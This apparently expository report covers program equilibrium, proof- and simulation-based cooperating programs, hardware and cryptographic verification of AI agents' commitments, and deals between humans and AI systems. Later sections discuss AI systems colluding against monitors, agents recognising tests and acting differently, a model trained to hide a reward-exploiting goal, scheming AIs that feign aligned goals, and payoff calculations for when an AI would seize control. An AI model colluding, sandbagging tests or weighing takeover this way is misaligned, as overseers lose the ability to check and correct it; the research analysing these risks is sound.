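The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let P be the sentence "if P is provable, then S is true". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Suppose that P has a proof. The system can then prove "if P is provable, then S is true". It can also check the proof of P, and so prove that P is provable. Together, these give it a proof of S. The theorem assumes that if S is provable, then S is true, so S is true. This shows that if P is provable, then S is true, which is exactly the sentence P. We have therefore proved P, and since P is provable, S is true.

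FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. This gives players a reason to make their cooperation conditional, which matters because defectors can easily exploit unconditional cooperators.

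### Proofs of limited length

FairBot is not yet practical because it would search forever if no proof existed. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none shows that the other program will cooperate. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

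The limit matters even against very simple opponents. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to 10 characters and meets a program that always defects, no proof of that fact fits within the limit, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Let S(*k*) be the statement that two copies of DUPOC with limit *k* cooperate, and let □ₖS(*k*) mean that S(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so

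□ₖS(*k*) → S(*k*)

Under a bounded version of Löb's theorem, if the system can prove this implication for every *k* above some value, then S(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters once *k* is large enough. The proof fits because the system can prove one general statement that covers every large *k*. Applying that statement to a particular *k* adds little more to the proof than the digits of *k*, and a trillion has only 13 digits.

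Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members to predict this result after about five minutes of discussion in small groups. About 95 per cent wrongly predicted that the search would fail and that both programs would defect.

The same argument shows that two copies of CUPOD *defect* against each other, although CUPOD cooperates by default and never exploits its opponents. A proof that both will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists if the limit on proof length is large enough. Critch and colleagues conclude that two human institutions that cooperate only because neither knows enough to predict betrayal may stop cooperating when they open their records to each other. Such institutions would do better to first adopt rules under which each cooperates once it knows that the other will.

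The programs do not have to be completely predictable. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 when *q* is 0.9.

It is less clear whether such programs could run in a reasonable time. The time needed to check every string of characters grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists how large the limit must be as an open problem. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the strings are searched in. If both programs check the right proof first, they cooperate almost at once. Designers could therefore supply a proof with the code, but only if the code is simple enough for somebody to find one. DUPOC defects against any program whose code is too complex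 to analyse, even one that would have cooperated.

### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Readers can rely on the proofs without trusting the models, because Lean rejects any invalid step.

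The project settled what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof about the programs into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

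Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper. One of its programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch and colleagues had claimed that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. A proof that the program will defect therefore also proves the statement that makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

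Nine of the 78 pairings of the twelve programs in the main set have outcomes that depend on an unsolved problem. In these pairings, one program has to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the same limit.

### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and used chance to keep the programs from running each other forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies that program's action. Conitzer and Oesterheld call his program εGroundedFairBot.

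When two such programs meet, A may simulate B, which may simulate A, and so on. But each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating the other. Eventually one of them does, and every program before it copies that choice, so both players' programs cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 100 if ε is 1 per cent.

We can check whether this deters defection. Suppose that the opponent's program cooperates with probability *c*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. In the standard game, the opponent gets 1, plus 2 if Oesterheld's program cooperates, minus 1 if its own program does. Its average payoff is therefore

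1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] − *c* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with *c*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, every choice gives it 2, and if ε is higher, it does best by defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. A larger ε makes the chain shorter but weakens the punishment for defecting. With ε at 1 per cent, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.02. With ε at 1/4, it gets 1.5, and the chain contains four programs on average.

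Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, but the program copies its opponent's move from a simulation instead of an earlier round. In two-player games, the same method can turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a game played once.

An opponent cannot cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because its program receives the same input both times. But a real AI agent with a clock, a memory or an internet connection might be able to tell the two situations apart and act differently in each.

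The programs described so far behave as follows against four kinds of opponent, assuming that the ones that search for proofs can search far enough:

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with an added comment | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
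| εGroundedFairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ε |

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That average is above one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations may multiply without end. A program could simulate one randomly chosen opponent instead, but it might then punish the wrong player.

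Cooper and colleagues show why with an example. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both share and player 1 leaves them alone, everyone gets 6. If player 2 stops sharing, it gets 11. The others can push it below 6 only if player 3 also stops sharing and player 1 takes 3 from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 sees only that player 2 has stopped sharing, it cannot tell whether player 2 started the conflict or is retaliating against player 3.

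Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers, which assigns each program a round in an imaginary repeated game. Programs in the first round act immediately. A program in any later round simulates the others in all the earlier rounds by giving them shortened versions of the list. The simulations always end, and each program can identify which program defected first.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

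Transparent programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem* for program games, similar to older theorems about repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them with some combination of strategies. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its *minimax* payoff, which is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff.

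For two players, the proof adapts CliqueBot. The players choose an outcome and submit programs that recognise each other. Each program plays its part in that outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the opponent most.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, so some equilibria are very unfair. Suppose A's program always cooperates with B's, while B's program defects against A's 40 per cent of the time. A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and B gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If A submits any other program, B's program always defects and A gets at most 1, so A does best by accepting the arrangement. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

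The players still have to choose among these equilibria. In Chicken, each driver can secure a payoff of 1 by swerving, so program equilibria can give the drivers 5 and 1, 1 and 5, or 3 each. When two factions divide a resource, one may submit a program that accepts only Nash's division, while the other submits one that accepts only Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Each program can detect this conflict, but that does not resolve it. A player could also exploit transparency by submitting a program that visibly rejects anything less than most of the gains. A later section discusses races to make such commitments.

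Programs that simulate each other can reach nearly all the outcomes that the folk theorem allows if they share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that some of those outcomes cannot be reached without one. Even so, a wide range of equilibria remains to choose from.

### Cooperation between similar agents

The theorems assume that each program can read all of the other's code, but real agents may know only that they resemble each other. For example, two people could use copies of the same AI system to negotiate on their behalf. One copy might reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and that it should therefore cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers disagree about this argument. *Evidential* decision theory supports it because one copy's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too, while *causal* decision theory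 rejects it because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues proposed a program game in which similarity can support cooperation even if this dispute remains unsettled. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives a single number measuring its similarity to its opponent and uses that number to choose an action, possibly at random. The players choose their programs before the number is calculated, so a player who submits a different program causes the number to change, and with it the opponent's action.

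For example, suppose both programs receive the same noisy score and cooperate if it is high enough. Two copies pass this test 95 per cent of the time, and a program that always defects passes 20 per cent of the time. If both players submit the copies, each gets 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 on average. A player who switches to the defector gets only 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Switching would be better only if the defector passed more than 47.5 per cent of the time. The score must therefore pick up differences that affect behaviour, since two systems could share nearly all their code but differ in the line that decides whether to cooperate.

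### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues develop a more general model of partial transparency. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the opponent's code. The probabilities might come from testing the opponent or from knowing which company built it.

Partial information about a player's program is provably useless if the player can always change what the program does without changing what the opponent observes. If both players can do this, the game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as it would without transparency, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Behavioural tests can fail for this reason, because an agent that can tell a test from a real interaction can cooperate in every test and defect in the real interaction.

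The researchers then ran simulations with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, a tit-for-tat program and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got −1.

With full transparency, the game had some equilibria with complete cooperation, others with complete defection, and one in which both players cooperated about 61 per cent of the time. Each simulated population started as a random mixture of the eight programs, and the programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in complete cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did.

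This is encouraging evidence about equilibrium selection, but only for a game where the best cooperative outcome is obvious. It does not show that a population would find a fair outcome when its members prefer different outcomes.

Next, the researchers varied transparency from 0, where a program learned nothing about which of the eight it was facing, to 1, where it knew exactly. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

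Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs with a caution level of 0.8 received information about their opponents' behaviour, they defected completely in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the code instead. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

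These thresholds do not measure how much information two real AI systems would need about each other to cooperate. The simulated programs started with the information that their opponent was one of eight, and the researchers had proved how most of the pairs would behave. The thresholds also depend on an assumption about how the remaining pairs would behave. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but full cooperation no longer appears at a single point.

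Duclaux and colleagues treat the cooperation in their model as a danger. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to check or argue against another, and these methods fail if the systems collude. A developer might therefore want to limit what a system and its overseer can learn about each other, even if it wants negotiating systems to be as transparent as possible.

### Language models that read and write programs

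Today's AI agents consist mainly of neural networks, which are very different from the short programs in the theorems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network stores its behaviour in millions of numbers with no readable structure. Feeding them into another network would take an enormous amount of computation, and that network would have no clear way to interpret them. Very different sets of numbers can also produce the same behaviour.

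Lin and colleagues therefore had language models write each agent's strategy as ordinary code. A model reads the opponent's program and writes one that should do well against it. The new program then plays the game, and the model revises it using a written report of its score and any runtime errors. The agents take turns improving their programs. Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents move around a grid and must cooperate to collect food.

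The agents in these tasks gain by coordinating, so the tasks give little evidence about agents with conflicting goals. The method also looks for the best response to the code it reads. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a program that always cooperates is to defect, while the best response to DUPOC is a program that provably cooperates. A language model that reads code well could therefore exploit other programs or cooperate with them, depending on whether they make their cooperation conditional.

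In 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested language models in games where they could see each other's source code. According to Lin and colleagues, this study relied on the models' existing ability to reason about code rather than on repeated revision, and mainly used simple games that can be written as payoff tables.

FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on proof, but a language model's reading of a program is only an estimate. Levine notes that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before any proof is available. He points to *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement like a share whose price is the statement's probability, and sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.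 This is a theoretical standard, and nobody has shown that language models' judgements about code meet it.

### How far neural networks are from the theorems

Step 3 of the proof-based argument requires the proof system to show, from the code alone, that each agent will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a few lines of code for DUPOC, but nobody knows how to prove anything similar for a large neural network. Developers can train a network to cooperate with agents that will cooperate in return, but this doesn't prove that it always will. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on the internal workings of networks will eventually identify features that other agents can reason about.

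Simulation requires less, because an agent can run a network without understanding it. But the agent needs either the other network's weights or access that it trusts, and rivals may not want to provide either. It also has to recreate everything that could influence the other agent's decision, including its instructions, its memory and the results of any searches it makes. If ε is 1/4, the chain of simulations takes four runs on average, which would be practical for short decisions but could be too many for an agent that works for days before deciding.

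Both approaches also leave the reasoning about equilibrium to the designers. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the theory explains why a rational person would submit a program such as εGroundedFairBot, but not how a learning system could discover for itself that it should behave that way.

Agents might avoid many of these problems by keeping the neural networks out of the final decision. Each of the two charitable funds could have its AI system write a short program that makes the donation and is simple enough for the other fund to analyse. The theorems would then apply to these programs, regardless of how the networks that wrote them work internally. Each fund would still need proof that the program it had read controlled the other fund's money.

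## How one agent can check another's commitments

One of the two charitable funds could publish a short program that donates to the fight against global warming whenever the other fund's program does, while a different program controls its money. Any code an agent shows a rival could be fake in this way. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) recognises this as an obstacle to putting program equilibrium into practice.

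The objection combines four questions that need different evidence: whether the program shown is the one running, what it will do, whether its owner can replace it or act through another agent, and what the program would have done in other circumstances.

### Is this the program that is running?

Some processors support hardware attestation. They can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including from the computer's operator. When the program starts, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Another party can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the code it has read. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that if the program adds its input and output to what the chip signs, the other party also learns that this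 exact program produced that output from that input.

Attestation need not slow an AI system much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed when running language models and 10 to 13 per cent when training them. Poorly configured systems lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure.

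That security has a serious gap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a signing key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security, and could then forge attestations for programs that the hardware was not protecting. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD servers.

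*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack physically. But when two rivals check each other, the machine's owner is the one with a reason to cheat. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer whose company uses this hardware, therefore separates proof of what software is running from proof of who physically controls the machine. Attestation normally proves only what software is running. Rivals that rely on it still have to trust whoever guards the building, so two states might need to guard it together.

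**Running the model again.** A verifier can avoid trusting the hardware by repeating the computation on its own machines. *DiFR* (2025) tests whether a provider's output matches what a trusted copy of the model would produce. Different chips can round numbers differently, which makes honest results look slightly wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. Repeating the computation works well for the funds' short programs, which both sides have already read. For a large model, the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt, and a rival may refuse to share either.

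**Cryptographic proofs.** A party can instead publish a cryptographic *commitment* to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the party provides a proof that a model with those weights gave that answer to that prompt. The proof system turns the computation into a very large set of equations and checks random combinations of them, which a false computation would almost certainly fail. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the chance that a false proof passes is about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

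Such proofs have become much faster to produce. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an early system took 88 seconds to prove the output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters, and a later one took just under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion. Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model takes, but the proof costs about 6 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

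Sable's proofs leak enough information that a verifier could recover secret weights after about 20,000 of them. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg also describes, keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally run models with floating-point numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chooses the same next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. An agent that wants to prove its decisions must therefore let the whole-number version make them. This may be acceptable for a few important decisions, but none of the four vendors covered by *Beyond Training* (2026) offers such proofs as a product.

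Checking random parts of a computation takes far less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. Spot checks suit customers who worry that a provider is saving money by running a cheaper model. The default settings in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) let a provider replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. But an agent that wants to break a promise may need to change only one token, such as the one that decides between cooperating and defecting. A verifier that checks 100 random tokens in an answer of 4,000 would find that change only 2.5 per cent of the time, so the decisive step in a commitment needs a full proof.

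### What will it do?

Proof that a particular neural network is running does not show how the network will behave. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that trusted hardware runs whatever code it receives, so it cannot show that an agent's intentions are good. To learn more, a verifier can test the agent or use *interpretability*, the study of a network's internal workings.

Checking another agent's commitments may require access to its weights and training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this goal. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. A rival would usually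 offer no more access than the fourth team had, since anyone who gets the weights can copy the agent. The experiment tested only one hidden goal, which the researchers had planted.

Parties could restrict what an agent can do so that they don't have to predict its behavior. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) place the agent in an attested sandbox called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the untrusted agent does most of the computation.

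In one example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that it has made all the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's 300-euro fee from escrow, and the family cannot withhold it.

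Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the contract, whatever its goals. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software, the hardware it runs on and the descriptions of what each tool does. They must also write down precisely what they want. Because no formula defines a good hotel, for example, the family and the agency agree in advance on a language model to rate hotels and treat its ratings as correct. The method suits payments and bookings much better than promises not to undermine someone.

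### Can its owner replace it or act through another agent?

An agent can pass every check and keep every promise while its owner breaks the deal by other means, such as changing the agent's instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions each time it runs, but does not repeat these checks on other agents the request later reaches. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent can still quietly acquire new tools. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a way to reduce such gaps by attesting the model, its fine-tuned additions, the agent's code, its policy and the user's input together.

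None of this shows that the owner has no second agent, and neither do cryptographic proofs. Song explains that a proof from his own system shows that the provider possesses a valid computation, but not which machine did what. A company could prove that its model decided to cooperate, but then act on another model's decision.

One response is to ensure that no agent is hidden. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes that developers report all their AI systems, register cryptographic commitments to them with an independent body, and get approval before using any of them, even internally. This would work only if inspectors could find all the computers capable of running an unreported system.

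**Escrow.** Each of the two charitable funds can deposit its $10,000 with a third party that both trust, which runs the two published programs and pays out as they direct. A hidden second program then has no money to spend. The verifier only has to confirm that no other agent can move the deposit, not identify every agent the other side owns. Besides the drawbacks of deposits described earlier, escrow is limited because parties cannot deposit everything that matters, such as a state's ability to launch an attack.

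If two agents have no suitable third party, they can create one by building a joint agent and transferring their resources to it, as Dai proposed. If they build it at a site where both can watch, each side sees which code goes into the machine, so neither has to accept a copy from the other. Once the original agents have handed over their resources, they can no longer use them to break the deal.

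If the new agent is a neural network, the parties also need to check its training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes repeating random segments of the declared training to see whether they produce the declared results. If someone had tampered with 5 of 1,000 segments, repeating 200 random ones would catch this about two thirds of the time and take a fifth of the original computation. Running a quick test on every segment might therefore work better. Cryptographic proofs are further from practical use here. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, proving a single check on 512 tokens took up to 131 seconds, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

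Even if the parties know exactly how they trained the new agent, they may not know what goals it has learned. They also need a safe way to transfer their resources to it. If one side hands over everything first, the other can keep its own resources and still benefit from a shared agent that serves both. Transferring one unit at a time limits this risk, because neither side is ever more than one unit ahead. But a party that declares 100 units and secretly owns 120 would still have 20 to use against the deal afterwards.

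### What would it have done in other circumstances?

A conditional commitment may never be tested, because its condition may never occur. If two agents cooperate because each has promised to punish defection, neither learns whether the other would have kept that promise. Attesting or proving what an agent did is therefore not enough to verify such a commitment.

A verifier could apply the same tools to invented situations, such as a prompt in which it appears to defect, and ask for proof of how the committed model responds. At the price Solberg reports, 3,000 such tests would cost about $190. If the model kept its promise in all of them, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that the model would break it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar situations, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

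One agent can test another by observing it in situations similar to those the commitment covers, but the tests may not be similar enough. The situation that matters most may be one in which the owner could gain a fortune by cheating, and an agent might recognise an invented version of it as a test and behave differently. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a short program, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

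DiGiovanni suggests that developers could make such commitments easier to check by separating an agent's initial demands from a "wrapper" that specifies when the agent will renegotiate them. A verifier might then need to understand only the wrapper. Under other agreements, part of the checking happens after the event, as a later section explains.

### Revealing secrets only to agents that will not exploit them

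Verification can also help with private information, the other main cause of conflict in Fearon's account. A strong party that can prove its strength often has a reason to do so. Once the strongest have done so, the next strongest want to distinguish themselves from those who stay silent, and so on until silence suggests weakness. Economists call this *unravelling*. It can fail if the inspection that proves a party's strength also reveals something others could use against it.

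DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries, A and B, on the verge of war over territory. To put numbers on their example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B's army is strong with probability 0.2 and weak otherwise. B would win a war with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Only B knows whether its army is strong. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

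War is worth 0.7 to a strong B and 0.3 to a weak one. If A offers 0.7, B always accepts and A keeps 0.3. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B fights and A gets 0.1 on average. B is weak with probability 0.8, so the low offer is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 to A. This is more than the 0.3 A would keep with the high offer, so A makes the low offer, and war breaks out whenever B is strong.

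B could prove its strength by letting in A's inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. If A launched a sneak attack on the weak site, it would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.3, but A would lose 0.2 by attacking the other site. Without an inspection, A would have to guess and would lose 0.05 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it would. A strong B that allowed inspection would then get an offer of 0.7 but lose 0.3 to the attack, leaving it with 0.4, so it prefers to refuse inspection and fight. A weak B also refuses, so A can't tell from a refusal whether B is strong.

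Now suppose each country can make binding commitments that the other can read. A commits to give 0.8 to a strong B and 0.3 to a weak B, and to leave the weak point alone. B commits to admit inspectors if and only if A has made this commitment.

| B's army | Without commitments | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak (80%)** | Deal: A 0.7, B 0.3 | Deal: A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| **Strong (20%)** | War: A 0.1, B 0.7 | Deal: A 0.2, B 0.8 |
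| **A's average** | 0.58 | 0.60 |

No one is worse off, and the war no longer happens. A weak B would like to pretend to be strong and get 0.8, but the inspectors would notice. If A makes any other commitment, B keeps its information private and A again gets at most 0.58.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result, a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's but for players with private information. A set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players could produce it if they knew each other's private information, and each player, knowing only its own, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. Every Pareto-optimal outcome that gives each player at least that much is therefore possible in equilibrium.

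An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges assumes that players cannot prove their secrets, so it also applies only to deals that give nobody a reason to lie. That requirement can make Pareto-optimal outcomes impossible. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that it can make a buyer and a seller miss some trades that would benefit both, if neither knows how much the other values the goods. Verified disclosure removes the requirement because nobody can lie about what the others have checked.

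The theorem makes strong assumptions. Players must start with the same probabilities for each other's secrets, be unable to fake what they disclose, and share a source of random numbers. They must also be able to read each other's commitments and be sure they are binding. The theorem does not determine which of the many possible deals the players reach, so two countries that insisted on different ones could still go to war.

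In the basic proof, each commitment recognises only one exact counterpart, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapted Oesterheld's simulation-based program to disclose secrets as well as cooperate. The program does both unconditionally with a small probability, which a cheat can exploit slightly. If the highest payoff in the game is 1 and that probability is 1 per cent, cheating gains at most 1/0.99² − 1, or about 0.02.

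Reading an agent's code could reveal its secrets before it has agreed to share them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only the actions and disclosures that the agents' commitments require. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent has refused to reveal, the box deletes its contents.

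The box makes no decisions, but both sides have to trust it with their secrets, which may be harder to arrange than trust in a computation. According to the post on physical integrity, if several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but each additional operator that holds a secret could also leak it.

### Promises between humans and AI systems

Humans who negotiate with an AI system can read its weights, run it thousands of times and invent the situations it faces. The AI may have no memory of earlier conversations and no independent way to check what they tell it. Its developer also controls the training data from which it learns how trustworthy the developer is. Humans therefore have some ways to check the AI's commitments, but the AI has very few ways to check theirs.

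This matters if a developer accidentally builds an AI with goals that conflict with those of humans. DiGiovanni's list of things that might be open to bargaining includes paying AIs for their work and for promising not to sabotage safety research. But as Ciliberto and colleagues note, the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that can be held liable for breaking a contract. The agent usually cannot enforce a contract either.

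**Contract rights.** In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving powerful AIs whose goals differ from humans' the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that humans and such AIs would by default face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Humans could shut down or retrain the AIs, the AIs could try to disempower humans, and each side would have reason to strike first. If the AIs had these rights, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would lose the value of future trade by attacking the other.

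The argument relies on repeated trade, so it weakens as an AI becomes more powerful. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 1 a year to an AI, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. All future trade is then worth 10. If seizing control is worth 100 and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, the AI does better by attacking once its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. Property rights could help it reach that point by letting it accumulate resources. Human courts would also enforce the contracts, and human legislatures could repeal the rights. Salib and Goldstein do not consider these rights a complete solution.

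*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) focuses on AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals but are not yet capable of taking over. Such an AI may expect its developers to replace it with a successor that has different goals, so it has little to gain by waiting. Humans could promise it some resources later in return for admitting its real goals or doing honest work on safety. The deal needs no change in the law if humans are willing to keep an informal promise, but the AI has to believe they will keep it.

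In *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025) therefore argues that developers should be truthful when they offer such deals. He suggests that a company reserve a special phrase for statements it guarantees to be true, teach its models what the phrase means, and prevent anyone else from using it. The promise also needs funding, which the company could place with an independent trustee who has a legal duty to pay, so that the AI would not depend entirely on the company's future managers. Publishing the arrangement widely before training would make it harder to fake than a line in a prompt.

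Developers use false scenarios to find out how their models behave, but false offers can lead an AI to refuse genuine ones. Suppose an AI values taking control at 100 and has a 2 per cent chance of achieving it by hiding its goals, so hiding is worth 2. A deal would give it 10 if humans keep their word and nothing if they do not, so it accepts only if it thinks the chance of receiving the 10 is above 20 per cent. If nine out of ten such offers are tests, the deal is worth only 1 to the AI, and it refuses even the genuine offer. Developers can reserve a phrase for genuine offers and continue other tests, but they can then never use a false promise to test how a model responds to that phrase.

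It is also hard to verify that the AI has kept its side of the bargain. A confession may be false, especially if the AI has learned that confessions are rewarded, and humans may be unable to tell honest safety research from subtle sabotage. Humans could delay payment until better tools, or more capable trusted AIs, can judge the work. The AI would then have to trust people it has never dealt with to judge it fairly and pay it years later. It may also want something that money cannot buy or that humans should not provide.

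## Incompatible commitments and the race to commit first

An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove that it will never lower a demand. In the game of Chicken, a driver does this by throwing away the steering wheel, but if both drivers do it, neither can swerve to avoid a crash.

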